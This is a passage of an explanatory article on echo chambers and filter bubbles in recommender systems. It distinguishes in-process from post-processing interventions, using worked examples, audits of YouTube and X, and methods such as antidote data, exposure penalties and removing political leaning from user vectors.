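# In-process and post-processing interventions against echo chambers in recommender systems

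## Recommenders, filter bubbles and echo chambers

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos, news articles or accounts for each user of a platform. Much of what people watch and read online reaches them through recommenders. YouTube's chief product officer said in 2018 that 70% of the videos people watch there come through recommendations, and *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) still cites that figure. A recommender estimates what a person will like from what that person did before, and critics have long worried that this fills the feed with views the person already holds. Proposed remedies either change how the recommender learns and computes its scores or rework the list it produces. Whether they can work depends on how a feed comes about and what kind of narrowing they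 are meant to undo.

### From clicks to a feed and back

Platforms log what users did with earlier recommendations, and engineers train a model to predict that behaviour as closely as possible. Some of the behaviour is explicit, such as a rating, but much of it is implicit. Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023), in *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, list purchases, site visits and clicks among the signals that recommenders use to infer preferences without asking anyone. Collaborative filtering, one common technique, suggests what people with similar histories liked, while content-based filtering suggests items that resemble the user's earlier choices. Commercial systems often combine them.

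The signals may also come from outside the platform. Many news sites carry Google's trackers, and Chouaki and colleagues tested whether reading articles on such sites changes YouTube's recommendations. They sent automated browsers to articles that fact-checkers had labelled false. Afterwards, the recommendations were closer to known false claims by 0.0134 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Similarity did not rise in a browser that blocks trackers. The shift is very small and the study, which used 100 browsers, is preliminary, so the result shows a possible route of influence but little about its size.

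Scoring every item in the catalogue each time a user opens the app would take too long, so a fast, rough retrieval step first cuts the catalogue to a candidate set of a few hundred or a few thousand items. The trained model, or base model, then scores each candidate for that user, typically by combining predictions of several actions, such as a click, a like or a long viewing. A further step assembles the list by sorting the candidates by score and removing duplicates, and it may reserve places for breaking news or channels the user follows.

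Display comes last. YouTube's homepage typically shows eight videos before the user scrolls, so many visitors never see the video ranked ninth.

The user's clicks then go back into the log, and the next round of training uses them. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) describe this feedback loop in *Segregation Before Polarization*: recommendations follow current preferences, the user responds, and the response refines the preferences that shape the next recommendations. An item that nobody sees collects no clicks, so the log contains no evidence on whether people would have liked it.

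### An example with four articles

Suppose a recommender has four candidate articles, A to D, for one user. It scores each article as topic match plus 0.4 times stance match, which is 1 if the article agrees with the user's political view and 0 if it disagrees.

| Article | Topic match | Stance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | agrees | 0.90 |
| B | 0.45 | agrees | 0.85 |
| C | 0.40 | agrees | 0.80 |
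| D | 0.60 | disagrees | 0.60 |

A, B and C are also much alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, each has a similarity of 0.9 to the other two and 0.2 to D.

D fits the user's interests best but ranks last, because agreement has a weight of 0.4 and D's topic match is only 0.10 higher than A's. If the screen has room for three articles, the user sees A, B and C. The weight of 0.4 may simply reflect that this user clicked on agreeing articles more often in the past, so this can happen without anyone writing a rule against opposing views. When the user clicks on A, the log gains another click on an agreeing article and no information about D, so it provides no new evidence for lowering the weight in the next round of training.

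### Not hearing the other side, and not trusting it

Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book in which he warned of "a unique universe of information for all of us". The term was loose from the start. Albert, Leysen and colleagues point out in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* that Pariser used it for the loss of chance discoveries, confirmation bias and the pull of stories about sex and power, among other things. In the more specific sense that is now common, a filter bubble is an information diet that personalization has narrowed so that it lacks other views.

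An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly encounter views they share and distrust or exclude outside voices. People often use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" interchangeably. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that this conflates two conditions with different causes and remedies.

Nguyen's "epistemic bubble" is any social structure that omits relevant voices, and a filter bubble is one in which technology causes the omission. The omission need not involve ill will. Nguyen imagines a person whose online friends are all intelligent and reliable professors of aesthetics. This person hears everything about new opera but could miss the country's slide into fascism, because even reliable sources can leave out important topics. The bubble can also lead to overconfidence, since someone who hears the same view from many friends may grow more confident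 in it, although the friends were selected for their agreement and their number proves little.

Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders clearly but dismiss what they say, because they trust outsiders far less than fellow members and share beliefs that justify the difference. Nguyen builds here on work by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella on the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who taught listeners that the mainstream press was corrupt and supplied counter-explanations for whatever it might report. If a leader predicts that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs, members discount the denial when it comes and see that the prediction was correct. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizzeria. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up. Users of the online forum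 where the theory had grown concluded that he was a paid actor.

The right remedy depends on this difference. Moving article D into the top three gives a user in a filter bubble what was missing, and the user has no prior reason to dismiss it. A member of an echo chamber has already been given reasons to distrust D, so Nguyen expects exposure to do nothing or to strengthen the group's beliefs. This argument is philosophical, relies on studies of conservative media, and does not estimate how many users of a given platform are in either condition. Nguyen also allows that one community can show both to varying degrees. But the argument does show that exposure data alone cannot rule out echo chambers. Several studies have called echo chambers a myth because most people visit media from across the political spectrum. Those visits are evidence against filter bubbles, but they do not show whether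 people believe what they find.

Computer science definitions of echo chambers tend to combine which opinions users encounter with how they treat opposing ones. *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) requires both that users interact only with supporting opinions and that they exclude and discredit other views. Under that definition, a recommender can directly change which opinions users are shown, but not whether they discredit the ones they disagree with.

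Polarization differs from filter bubbles and echo chambers because it describes a population. In *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define it as the separation of communities into opposing camps with little middle ground. Affective polarization is dislike of the other political side. Researchers often measure it in surveys by asking people to rate that side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

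Like-minded clusters and population-wide divisions in opinion need not develop at the same time. Zhao and colleagues simulated 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1, who moved towards posts within 0.45 of their own opinion and could unfollow authors further away. When the simulated recommender picked posts close to each user's opinion, the network tended to split into like-minded clusters before opinions across the population diverged. When it picked posts from accounts with shared connections, opinions more often diverged first. The model's rules build in much of this clustering, so the simulation is weak evidence about real networks, but it does show that measuring only clustering or only divergence can miss the other for some time.

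### Two measures of exposure

The simplest measure of a narrow feed is the cross-cutting ratio, which is the number of opposing items a user sees divided by all the items they see. Someone who sees 20 political posts, 5 of them from the other side, has a ratio of 5/20, or 0.25.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a feed spreads over categories. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the categories, the entropy is

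H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

For the feed of 15 agreeing and 5 opposing posts, the entropy is H = −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits. An even split gives 1 bit, the maximum for two categories, and 20 agreeing posts give 0. In the four-article example, the list A, B, C scores zero on both measures. Replacing C with D raises the ratio to 1/3 and the entropy to about 0.92 bits.

Entropy and the cross-cutting ratio can give conflicting results. A feed with 15 agreeing and 5 opposing posts has the same entropy as one with 5 agreeing and 15 opposing posts, 0.81 bits, but the cross-cutting ratio is 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. A left-wing user who sees ten far-left and ten moderate-left posts has an entropy of 1 bit and a cross-cutting ratio of zero. Entropy values are comparable only between studies that use the same categories and logarithm base.

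*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi et al., 2026) used entropy to compare several orderings of the same 30 YouTube suggestions for users with right-leaning histories. The top ten in YouTube's own order had an entropy of 1.51 across ideological classes. Using a language model or a text-similarity measure to reorder the suggestions to match the user's viewing history lowered the top ten's entropy to between 1.29 and 1.35.

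### How much of the narrowing comes from recommenders

Outsiders cannot inspect a platform's code, so they audit its output, often with "sock puppets", automated accounts or browsers that watch chosen videos and record what the platform then suggests. For *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets, each on 100 videos from a single band of the political spectrum. The recommender favoured each puppet's side but still suggested videos from the other. Of the top eight homepage videos, 57.2% matched the side of the very-left puppets and 68.7% that of the very-right ones. The cross-cutting ratio was 23% for the very-left puppets and about 14% for the very-right. Following the chain of "up next" videos made the suggestions only slightly more extreme.

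Such an audit cannot show what people would have watched without the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took real viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users and had four logged-in bots watch the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules, taking the top suggestion in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. Because all four had given YouTube the same history, comparing what they watched afterwards separates the effect of the person's choices from that of the recommender.

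On average, the three rule-following bots ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched. The gap was small for centrist users and grew with the amount of far-right material in the history. In a further experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

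These results are more compatible than the headlines suggest because the studies made different comparisons. Haroon and colleagues measured how far recommendations lean towards a user's side, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what heavy partisans choose for themselves. A feed can lean clearly to the right and still be milder than the viewer's own taste. A weakness of the counterfactual design is that people in the panel had recommendations on their screens when they made their choices, so their measured preferences already reflect some of the recommender's past influence. The bots also ran at high speed in early 2023, on a system that YouTube had changed substantially in 2019.

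Skew can also arise without personalization. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, ran more than 12,000 sessions in YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign, each from a browser with no history. YouTube recommended videos by far-left political figures 444,116 times and by far-right figures 150,927 times, but videos by figures from the moderate left, centre and moderate right only 1,415 times in total. The imbalance was present from the first step, and viewing history then sustained it but added little. The audit does not establish how much of the imbalance reflects the supply of videos, since moderate politicians ran very few of the channels that YouTube recommended most. Even so, switching personalization off would not remedy such a skew.

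Auditors disagree about which side YouTube favours. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) conclude that *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, however, 44% of the first homepage suggestions that centrist puppets received were right or very right, and 30% were from the centre. YouTube is also not representative of every platform. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a 2021 audit of Twitter by Bandy and Diakopoulos, in which the algorithmic feed showed more niche partisan accounts and fewer bipartisan sources.

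On balance, users' own choices seem to account for more of the narrowing than recommenders do, at least on YouTube since 2019. Recommendations still have some effect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave people on a copy of YouTube either balanced suggestions or suggestions mostly from one side. The mix of suggestions affected which videos people watched but barely changed their attitudes.

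Literature reviews also disagree. Areeb and colleagues found evidence of filter bubbles in recommenders, while Wang and colleagues call the evidence mixed across platforms and metrics. The reviews differ partly because researchers use "filter bubble" to mean different things. Albert and colleagues coded 40 empirical studies for their 2026 review and found three meanings: a narrow range of items in the recommender's output, a narrow range of items that users click on or watch, and a gradual hardening of users' preferences. They chose the studies for variety, so the review does not show how common each meaning is.

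Some of the three meanings can apply to a person while others do not. A very-left user whose homepage is 23% opposing videos is not in a sealed bubble by the first meaning, but the second applies fully if the user never clicks on those videos. If a remedy raised the share to 40% and the user still clicked on none of them, it would count as a success in a study of recommendations but a failure in a study of viewing.

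## Where the line between in-process and post-processing falls

Engineers can counter a narrow feed by changing the data on which the recommender trains (pre-processing), how it learns or computes its scores (in-process), or the scored list (post-processing). These three categories come from research on fairness in machine learning. Authors who apply them to echo chambers draw the lines between them in different places, so the same remedy can appear in different categories.

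### From unfair decisions to one-sided feeds

Fairness research began with models that inform decisions about people and treat some groups worse than others. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, 2018) sorts the remedies into three kinds. Pre-processing transforms the training data, in-processing changes the learning objective or the model, and post-processing corrects the outcomes of a finished model. A bank whose model scores loan applicants could correct biased records of past loans, penalize the model during training for unequal error rates, or leave the model unchanged and set different approval thresholds for its scores.

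Alatawi and colleagues applied this scheme to echo chambers in 2021. They argued that recommending only content that leaves out other opinions is unfair to users, so the remedies for unfair recommenders should also apply to one-sided ones. The analogy is loose, because fairness measures usually compare how a system treats different people or groups, and a recommender that gave every user an equally one-sided feed could pass such a comparison. The scheme is still useful as a list of places where an engineer can intervene.

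The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues contains the fullest current version of this classification. It divides pre-processing into relabelling, resampling and modifying the data. Relabelling might discount clicks on an item that the platform showed to nearly everyone, since those clicks partly reflect exposure. Resampling gives under-represented content a larger share of the training set, and modification can add synthetic viewing histories. The survey lists five families of in-process methods, including penalties in the training objective and corrections that subtract the effect of an item's popularity from its score. Post-processing methods select or order a base model's output to promote diversity.

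### Competing criteria

Alatawi and colleagues define post-processing by timing, as whatever happens after the recommendation, "with or without any changes to the data or the algorithm". Wang and colleagues look at whether the base model stays unchanged, but their wording varies. They first describe in-processing in terms of training-time objectives, then extend it to adjustments of the scoring function after training. Subtracting a popularity correction from a trained model's output counts as in-processing only under the wider description.

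In *Mitigating Filter Bubbles within Deep Recommender Systems*, Anand, Yang and Zhao (2021) trained a neural network to predict which channel a user of the live-video site Twitch would watch next, using data from 2,000 users and about 1,740 channels. They estimated that recommendations outside a user's usual cluster of channels were influenced most by training examples of users with narrow histories who had moved to a new cluster. They then changed the mix of training examples and retrained the network, which raised the diversity of recommendations by 40–90% with minor losses of accuracy. The clusters grouped channels by shared audience, so the gain does not show that anyone saw more opposing views.

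Anand and colleagues call this an intervention at training time, while Wang and colleagues classify the paper as pre-processing. Both descriptions are accurate, because changing the data can be equivalent to changing the learning. If a training objective adds up the errors over all examples, duplicating an example has the same effect as doubling its weight in the objective.

Others classify interventions by who makes them, which assumes that platforms change models and outsiders rework lists. That assumption does not hold on Bluesky, a social network where users can run feeds for others. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) examined 1,366 public Bluesky feeds, each with its own independently operated recommendation algorithm. An operator who changes how such a feed scores posts intervenes in-process without being the platform. Independent operation does not guarantee even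 treatment. Wang and Singhal compared sets of posts with identical text and similar age, and in 33% of these sets one copy made a feed's top 50 while another did not.

The word "ranking" causes most of the confusion, because engineers use it both for computing scores and for putting items in order. In the code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, the neural network that predicts likes and replies is called Heavy Ranker (Li and Gao, 2026, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*). *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) also uses "ranking" for the stage that scores each post. A proposal to "change the ranking" can therefore mean changing the scores, which is in-process, or reordering items without changing their scores, which is post-processing.

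### Whether the scores change

One test that avoids the ambiguity classifies an intervention as in-process if it changes how the recommender learns or computes its scores, and as post-processing if it takes the scores as given and changes only the recommendation list.

The four articles from the earlier example scored 0.90 (A), 0.85 (B), 0.80 (C) and 0.60 (D), with a weight of 0.4 for agreement with the user's views. Engineers could make an in-process change by cutting that weight to 0.05. A would then score 0.55, B 0.50 and C 0.45, while D would stay at 0.60, so the top three would be D, A and B. Or they could make a post-processing change by keeping the scores and adding a rule that one of every three places goes to an opposing article. The top three would then be A, B and D.

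The cross-cutting ratio is 1/3 in both cases, so measuring the feed alone cannot show which kind of intervention produced it. The new weight affects every list that uses the score, while the rule affects only the lists to which engineers attach it. D drops back to last place as soon as they remove the rule.

This separation holds only for one pass through the system. Because of the feedback loop, a click on D can later raise the scores of similar articles, whichever intervention put D on the screen, so post-processing doesn't change the current base model but can change the next one.

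### Antidote data

Pre-processing changes the scores by changing the training data. Rastegarpanah and colleagues proposed adding ratings by invented users, which they call "antidote data", to the real ratings. They tried this on matrix factorization, a form of collaborative filtering that represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The recommender predicts a rating by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the item's corresponding number and adding up the products. Training finds the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings. The invented users' ratings therefore change the items' numbers, which the recommender uses in its predictions for every real user.

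The method finds suitable ratings in a loop:

1. Start with a set of invented users and train the recommender on the real and invented ratings together.
2. Measure polarization, defined as how far the predicted ratings for the same item differ between users.
3. Calculate for each invented rating whether raising or lowering it would reduce polarization, and move it a small step in that direction without leaving the rating scale.
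4. Retrain and repeat until the ratings settle.

Adding about 1% more users typically improved polarization or fairness by around 50%. Alatawi and colleagues note that accuracy falls along with polarization, which they expect because the accurate recommendations had created the polarization. Rastegarpanah and colleagues emphasize that overall accuracy stays good because the original data remain intact. The two statements are compatible if the loss of accuracy is small.

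The polarization measure is a poor guide to what users see. Suppose the recommender predicts that a left-wing user will rate a left-wing article 5 and a right-wing article 1, and makes the opposite predictions for a right-wing user. If antidote data change all the 5s to 4s and the 1s to 2s, the gap between the two users falls from 4 points to 2 on each article. But each user's own side still ranks first, so the cross-cutting ratio of a short list may not change.

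Outsiders could supply antidote data by opening accounts and rating items, without access to the platform's code. The full method requires knowledge of how the recommender trains, but Rastegarpanah and colleagues also offer simpler variants that require less. They adapted the technique from data-poisoning attacks, in which someone manipulates a recommender by feeding it false ratings, so a platform might find it hard to distinguish antidote data from an attack.

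### Cases with a clear answer

The table applies the test to eight interventions. Most of the answers are clear, though some contradict the labels that engineers use.

| Intervention | Effect on the scores | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| New weights on predicted likes and replies | Changes the formula | In-process |
| Chronological feed built by the platform | Replaces scores with posting times | In-process |
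| Language model that reorders a scored list | None | Post-processing |
| Browser extension that reorders or hides posts | None | Post-processing by a third party |
| Warning label | None, and the list stays the same | Neither |
| Author-diversity adjustment on X | Lowers finished scores after comparing posts | Post-processing |
| Offset subtracted from each item's score | Changes the formula, but not the model | In-process by convention |
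| Rule applied while a model generates a list | Changes the scores of later items | Between the two |

Changing the weights in a ranking formula is an in-process intervention, even though it doesn't involve retraining a model. X's recommender predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or report a post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Li and Gao describe the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like had a weight of 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights, including 5.0 for a reply.

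If one post has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, the first scores 0.285 and the second 0.43 under the 2023 weights. Lowering the reply weight to 5.0 and keeping the like weight unchanged gives scores of 0.20 and 0.175, so the first post now ranks above the second.

In-process changes can therefore be quick and take little effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms often tweak such weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the published code, an X user called Mick reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 four changes later.

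Changing the weights in a recommender's scoring formula may achieve less than changing the formula itself. Li and Gao rebuilt X's recommender in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. Scaling down the score of any post predicted to draw too few replies and quotes reduced the advantage substantially. Both changes are in-process. The result concerns misinformation, so it does not show that a similar rule would expose users to more opposing views.

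A language model that reorders scored candidates does post-processing, as in Ghasemian and colleagues' experiment with 30 YouTube suggestions. Language models can also work in-process. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code can attach 13 annotations to each post, all produced by X's language model Grok. Some annotations feed into the scoring model and so change the scores, while four filters use annotations to remove posts after scoring. The annotation layer is off by default in the released code, and X sets the production value elsewhere. In the May 2026 version, the scoring model itself is a Grok-based transformer, according to the description X (2026) published with the code.

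A browser extension works on posts that the platform has already delivered, so any change it makes to them is post-processing. Chronological ordering is in-process when the platform sorts all posts from followed accounts by time, because posting time then replaces the learned score. An extension that sorts the delivered posts by time only reorders what the recommender has already chosen. In the four-article example, the extension could move C above A but could not restore D, which never reached the browser, unless it fetched articles itself.

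Warning labels don't change an item's score or its place. Alatawi and colleagues group them with fact-checks and accuracy prompts as "human-focused" prevention, separate from the three algorithmic kinds. Labels can still affect how people read the rest of a feed, since users may more readily believe an unlabelled false headline when other headlines have labels. If a platform also lowers the score of a labelled post, that demotion is a separate, in-process intervention.

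### Where scoring begins and ends

The harder cases arise because real recommenders do not finish their scores in one step. X has published its code several times, and Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that the release of August 2026 includes the system for filtering problematic content. X describes the May 2026 version as a sequence:

1. Gather candidates from accounts the user follows and from the wider network.
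2. Remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked or muted authors.
3. Predict the probability of 15 actions for each remaining post and combine them in a weighted sum.
4. Lower the scores of further posts by the same author.
5. Adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow.
6. Sort by final score, keep the top posts and run last checks for spam, violence and deleted material.

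X counts everything from the predictions to the adjustment for unfollowed accounts as scoring. The author-diversity step nevertheless resembles a re-ranker. The *X Algorithm Playbook*, an independent guide to the code, gives its formula as

multiplier = (1 − floor) × decayᵏ + floor,

where k is 0 for an author's highest-scoring post, 1 for the next and so on. With an illustrative decay of 0.8 and floor of 0.2, the multipliers are 1, 0.84 and about 0.71. If one author had written articles A, B and C, their scores would become 0.90, 0.71 and 0.57, and D would take third place with 0.60. If three like-minded authors had written them, nothing would change. The step can bring in an opposing view, but only when the agreeing posts share an author.

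X's step for comparing posts by the same author counts as post-processing because it needs their finished scores to work out which comes first. The transformer doesn't make this comparison, since X prevents candidates from influencing one another inside the model so that a post's score does not depend on the other posts in the batch. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale also found an experimental re-ranker in the May code that adds diversity across the list. This is also post-processing, as the term "re-ranker" indicates.

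An offset that ignores the rest of the list is more difficult to place. The popularity correction that Wang and colleagues describe has the form

new score = old score − γ × popularity,

where γ sets the strength of the correction. X's adjustment for unfollowed accounts multiplies instead of subtracting. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found a default factor of 0.75 for posts from such accounts and another 0.75 for replies, so a reply by someone the user does not follow keeps 0.5625 of its original score. Both adjustments use the output of an unchanged model, and anyone with access to the scores could do the same arithmetic afterwards and arrive at the same list.

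Wang and colleagues treat such offsets as in-process. This convention is sensible if an item's score includes every calculation that concerns the item alone, and post-processing begins where items are compared or the list is edited. An engineer who regards the model's raw output as the score would call the same offset post-processing. The list is identical either way, so the label can't explain a difference in accuracy between two studies of such offsets.

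A similar problem arises at the start of scoring. Wang and colleagues classify shaping the candidate set as pre-processing, along with changing the training data, although a platform assembles a new candidate set for each request. Adding opposing articles to the set does not change the scoring formula, but it does more than edit a scored list, because articles that had no chance of appearing now receive a score. On X, a trained model retrieves posts from the wider network by comparing numerical profiles of users and posts. Retraining that model would be an in-process change to retrieval but would not change the final scoring formula.

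Published code is better evidence of what kind of intervention a platform uses than of how strong it is. All 30 weights in the 2025 release default to zero, and X sets the working values outside the code. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the running system depends on a model, list or setting that the release lacks. They also found code from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer uses, including three old pipelines. Weights published later supplied some of the missing information, but Mick still could not confirm from the public code whether one new scoring rule was active.

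### Recommenders that generate the list

Generative recommenders do away with the sequence on which the test relies. OneRec, which the Chinese video platform Kuaishou introduced in 2025, uses a single model in place of separate retrieval and ranking stages. It represents each video by a short code and produces the codes for a list one after another, much as a language model produces words. Such a model still computes numbers that resemble scores, but they are probabilities for the next item given the user's history and the items already chosen:

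P(list) = P(item 1) × P(item 2 | item 1) × P(item 3 | items 1 and 2) × …

In-process interventions are easy to apply to models that generate a list one item at a time. Engineers can reward the model for varied lists during training, and because the model takes earlier items into account when choosing each new one, it can learn to make the whole list diverse. Removing or reordering items after the model has finished is still post-processing, but there are fewer items to work with. A conventional pipeline leaves hundreds of scored candidates from which to replace a removed item, whereas a generated list has no spare items unless the model produces several lists.

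Using a transformer does not by itself create this difficulty. X's 2026 recommender also uses one, but it retrieves, scores and sorts posts in separate steps, so the test works there as it does for older systems.

A rule applied while the model generates a list is neither purely in-process nor purely post-processing. Suppose the model has chosen two agreeing articles and the engineers forbid a third. Like a filter, the rule removes options without changing the model's parameters. But the opposing article that takes third place becomes part of the context for the fourth choice, which changes the probabilities the model computes from then on. A rule can therefore alter the scores of every item after the one it acts on, so a rule that acts only on the last item is in effect a filter.

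## In-process methods: changing what the recommender learns and how it scores

In-process methods change the scores themselves, most often by giving training a second goal. A recommender normally learns by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the behaviour in the log. Wang and colleagues write the version with a second goal as

loss = recommendation loss + λ × mitigation penalty.

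The recommendation loss falls as the model gets better at predicting users' choices. One common version adds −ln p for each item a user clicked, where p is the model's predicted click probability. A prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a prediction of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training pushes the model to predict high probabilities for the items users clicked.

The mitigation penalty measures what the engineers want less of, such as a strong preference for articles that agree with the user. The penalty has to be calculable, so penalizing political agreement requires an estimate of each article's stance and each user's. The penalty strength, λ, sets how much the penalty counts relative to prediction accuracy. At λ = 0 the recommender is an ordinary one, and as λ rises, training gives up more accuracy to lower the penalty. The log doesn't determine λ, so engineers have to choose it,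 typically by training the model at several values and comparing the results.

Other in-process methods adjust each score instead of changing the loss, and some change both. Adding a term also works beyond a single feed. Chitra and Musco add a penalty to the objective of a platform that reshapes a whole social network.

### Shrinking the weight on agreement

In the four-article example, an article's score is its topic match plus w times its stance match, and the log favours w = 0.4. Let the recommendation loss be the squared distance from 0.4 and the penalty be the square of the weight:

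loss = (w − 0.4)² + λw².

The loss is lowest where its slope, 2(w − 0.4) + 2λw, is zero, which gives w = 0.4/(1 + λ).

| λ | w | A | B | C | D | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 | A, D, B |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.60 | D, A, B |

At λ = 2, article D rises from last place to second. It passes C once λ exceeds 1, B at about 1.67 and A at 3. A penalty of 0.5 cuts the weight by a third but doesn't change what the user sees, so a smaller weight in the model doesn't by itself show that the feed is more varied.

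The new weight affects every list but does not guarantee an opposing article in any of them. If the next candidates are an agreeing article with a topic match of 0.70 and an opposing one with 0.50, they score 0.83 and 0.50 at λ = 2, so the agreeing article still ranks higher. The change also moves useful agreeing items down the list, such as notices of local party meetings for a reader who supports that party and wants to see them.

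Misclassifying a user's political side can reverse the effect. Suppose the model uses the same stance weight for everyone and classifies a left-wing user as right-wing. The stance term then raises the scores of right-wing articles, so shrinking it shows this user fewer opposing views than before.

### Penalizing exposure

The simplest penalties need no political labels because they act on how often the recommender has shown an item. Wang and colleagues give a version in which exposure lowers the estimated probability that a user picks item i:

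P(i) = exp(mᵢ − δEᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ − δEⱼ).

Here mᵢ is how well the item suits the user, Eᵢ is its exposure, δ is the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over all the items on offer. Suppose a heavily shown article has m = 1.0 and E = 0.6, and a rarely shown one has m = 0.8 and E = 0.1. Without the penalty, the user has a 55% chance of picking the first. With δ = 1, that chance falls to 43%, and the rarely shown article becomes the more likely choice.

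Uniform penalties of this kind have performed poorly. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2020) tested an earlier penalty that pushes popular items down during training. The tests used five datasets of news, films, restaurants and places, with test sets built so that popular items had no advantage. On all five, adding the penalty to matrix factorization still reduced the hit rate at 20, which measures how often the top twenty recommendations contain an item the user chose. The rate fell from 0.111 to 0.093 on the news dataset Adressa. Wei and colleagues attribute the poor results to the penalty's uniformity, because it pushes a popular item down even for the users it suits best.

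For recommenders that generate a list code by code, newer methods replace penalties on whole items. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026) shows mathematically that ordinary training gives the codes of rare items too little signal, and that the bias grows with each step of generation. Its method, Ghost, adds explicit negative examples to the training objective and changes how codes are assigned to items. Less popular items gain substantially, but overall performance drops slightly.

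How often an item is shown is easy to count but only loosely related to its viewpoint. A rarely shown article may express a more extreme version of the user's own politics, while the most widely shown item may be a mainstream report that readers on both sides trust. Penalizing frequently shown items could therefore narrow the political range of a feed even if it adds variety to the items.

### Removing a leaning from the user's profile

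Many recommenders represent each user by a list of numbers, as matrix factorization does. A method from 2022 called TD-VAE-CF removes the political part of this list, or vector, and keeps the rest. Gao, Shen and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Filter Bubble while Maintaining Relevance*, built it on a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a user's history into a vector and then expands the vector into a predicted rating for every item. The method has four steps:

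1. Train the recommender in the usual way.
2. Draw ten users who were active only in communities on one side, such as Reddit's Republicans, and ten who were active only on the other, such as DemocraticSocialism.
3. Find the direction that best separates the two groups' vectors. Repeat with 100 random draws and average the directions to get v.
4. Subtract part of each user's vector along v, and predict ratings from what remains.

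The subtraction is

new z = z − s × (z·v / ‖v‖²) × v,

where z is the user's vector, z·v measures how far it points along v, and s runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal). Suppose the first number in a vector stands for politics and the second for interest in the economy. A right-leaning user has z = (3, 2). A right-wing economics community at (1, 1) scores 3 + 2 = 5, and a left-wing one at (−1, 1) scores −3 + 2 = −1. With s = 1 the user becomes (0, 2) and both communities score 2. The interest in economics survives intact.

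This is an in-process change because the scores come from a different vector, even though the trained network stays the same. The original formula subtracts each user's own leaning, but Wang and colleagues' survey simplifies it to adding a fixed multiple of v to every user. Taken literally, the simplified version would push everyone the same way, including users who already lean in that direction.

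Gao and colleagues tested the method on 9,849 Reddit users and 9,892 communities. As s increased, the top 50 recommendations for Republican-leaning users moved from the Republican side towards the middle. At any level of accuracy, the lists covered the two sides more evenly than those of a standard re-ranker. But they also contained fewer communities from either extreme. A variant for designers who want to cover the whole spectrum removes the political part of the vector, makes ten copies with random political leanings, and averages the ratings they produce. This widens the spread, but accuracy falls faster.

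TD-VAE-CF needs few labels, since a handful of clearly partisan communities is enough to find v, but it depends heavily on the choice of those communities. If the Republican communities in the sample also attract older users or people from rural areas, v will contain age and region as well as politics, and the subtraction will remove interests unrelated to either party. The plots of recommendations moving to the middle would not reveal this, because they measure each community's position along the same v.

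### Hiding communities from the model

*Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) uses no political labels. Its framework, CD-CGCN, applies a standard community-detection algorithm to the network of users and the items they chose, assigning each user and item to a group with many links inside it and few to other groups. In data from Gowalla, a service where people recorded places they visited, 78% of the items in users' histories came from their own community, compared with about 90% of the top twenty recommendations from ordinary models.

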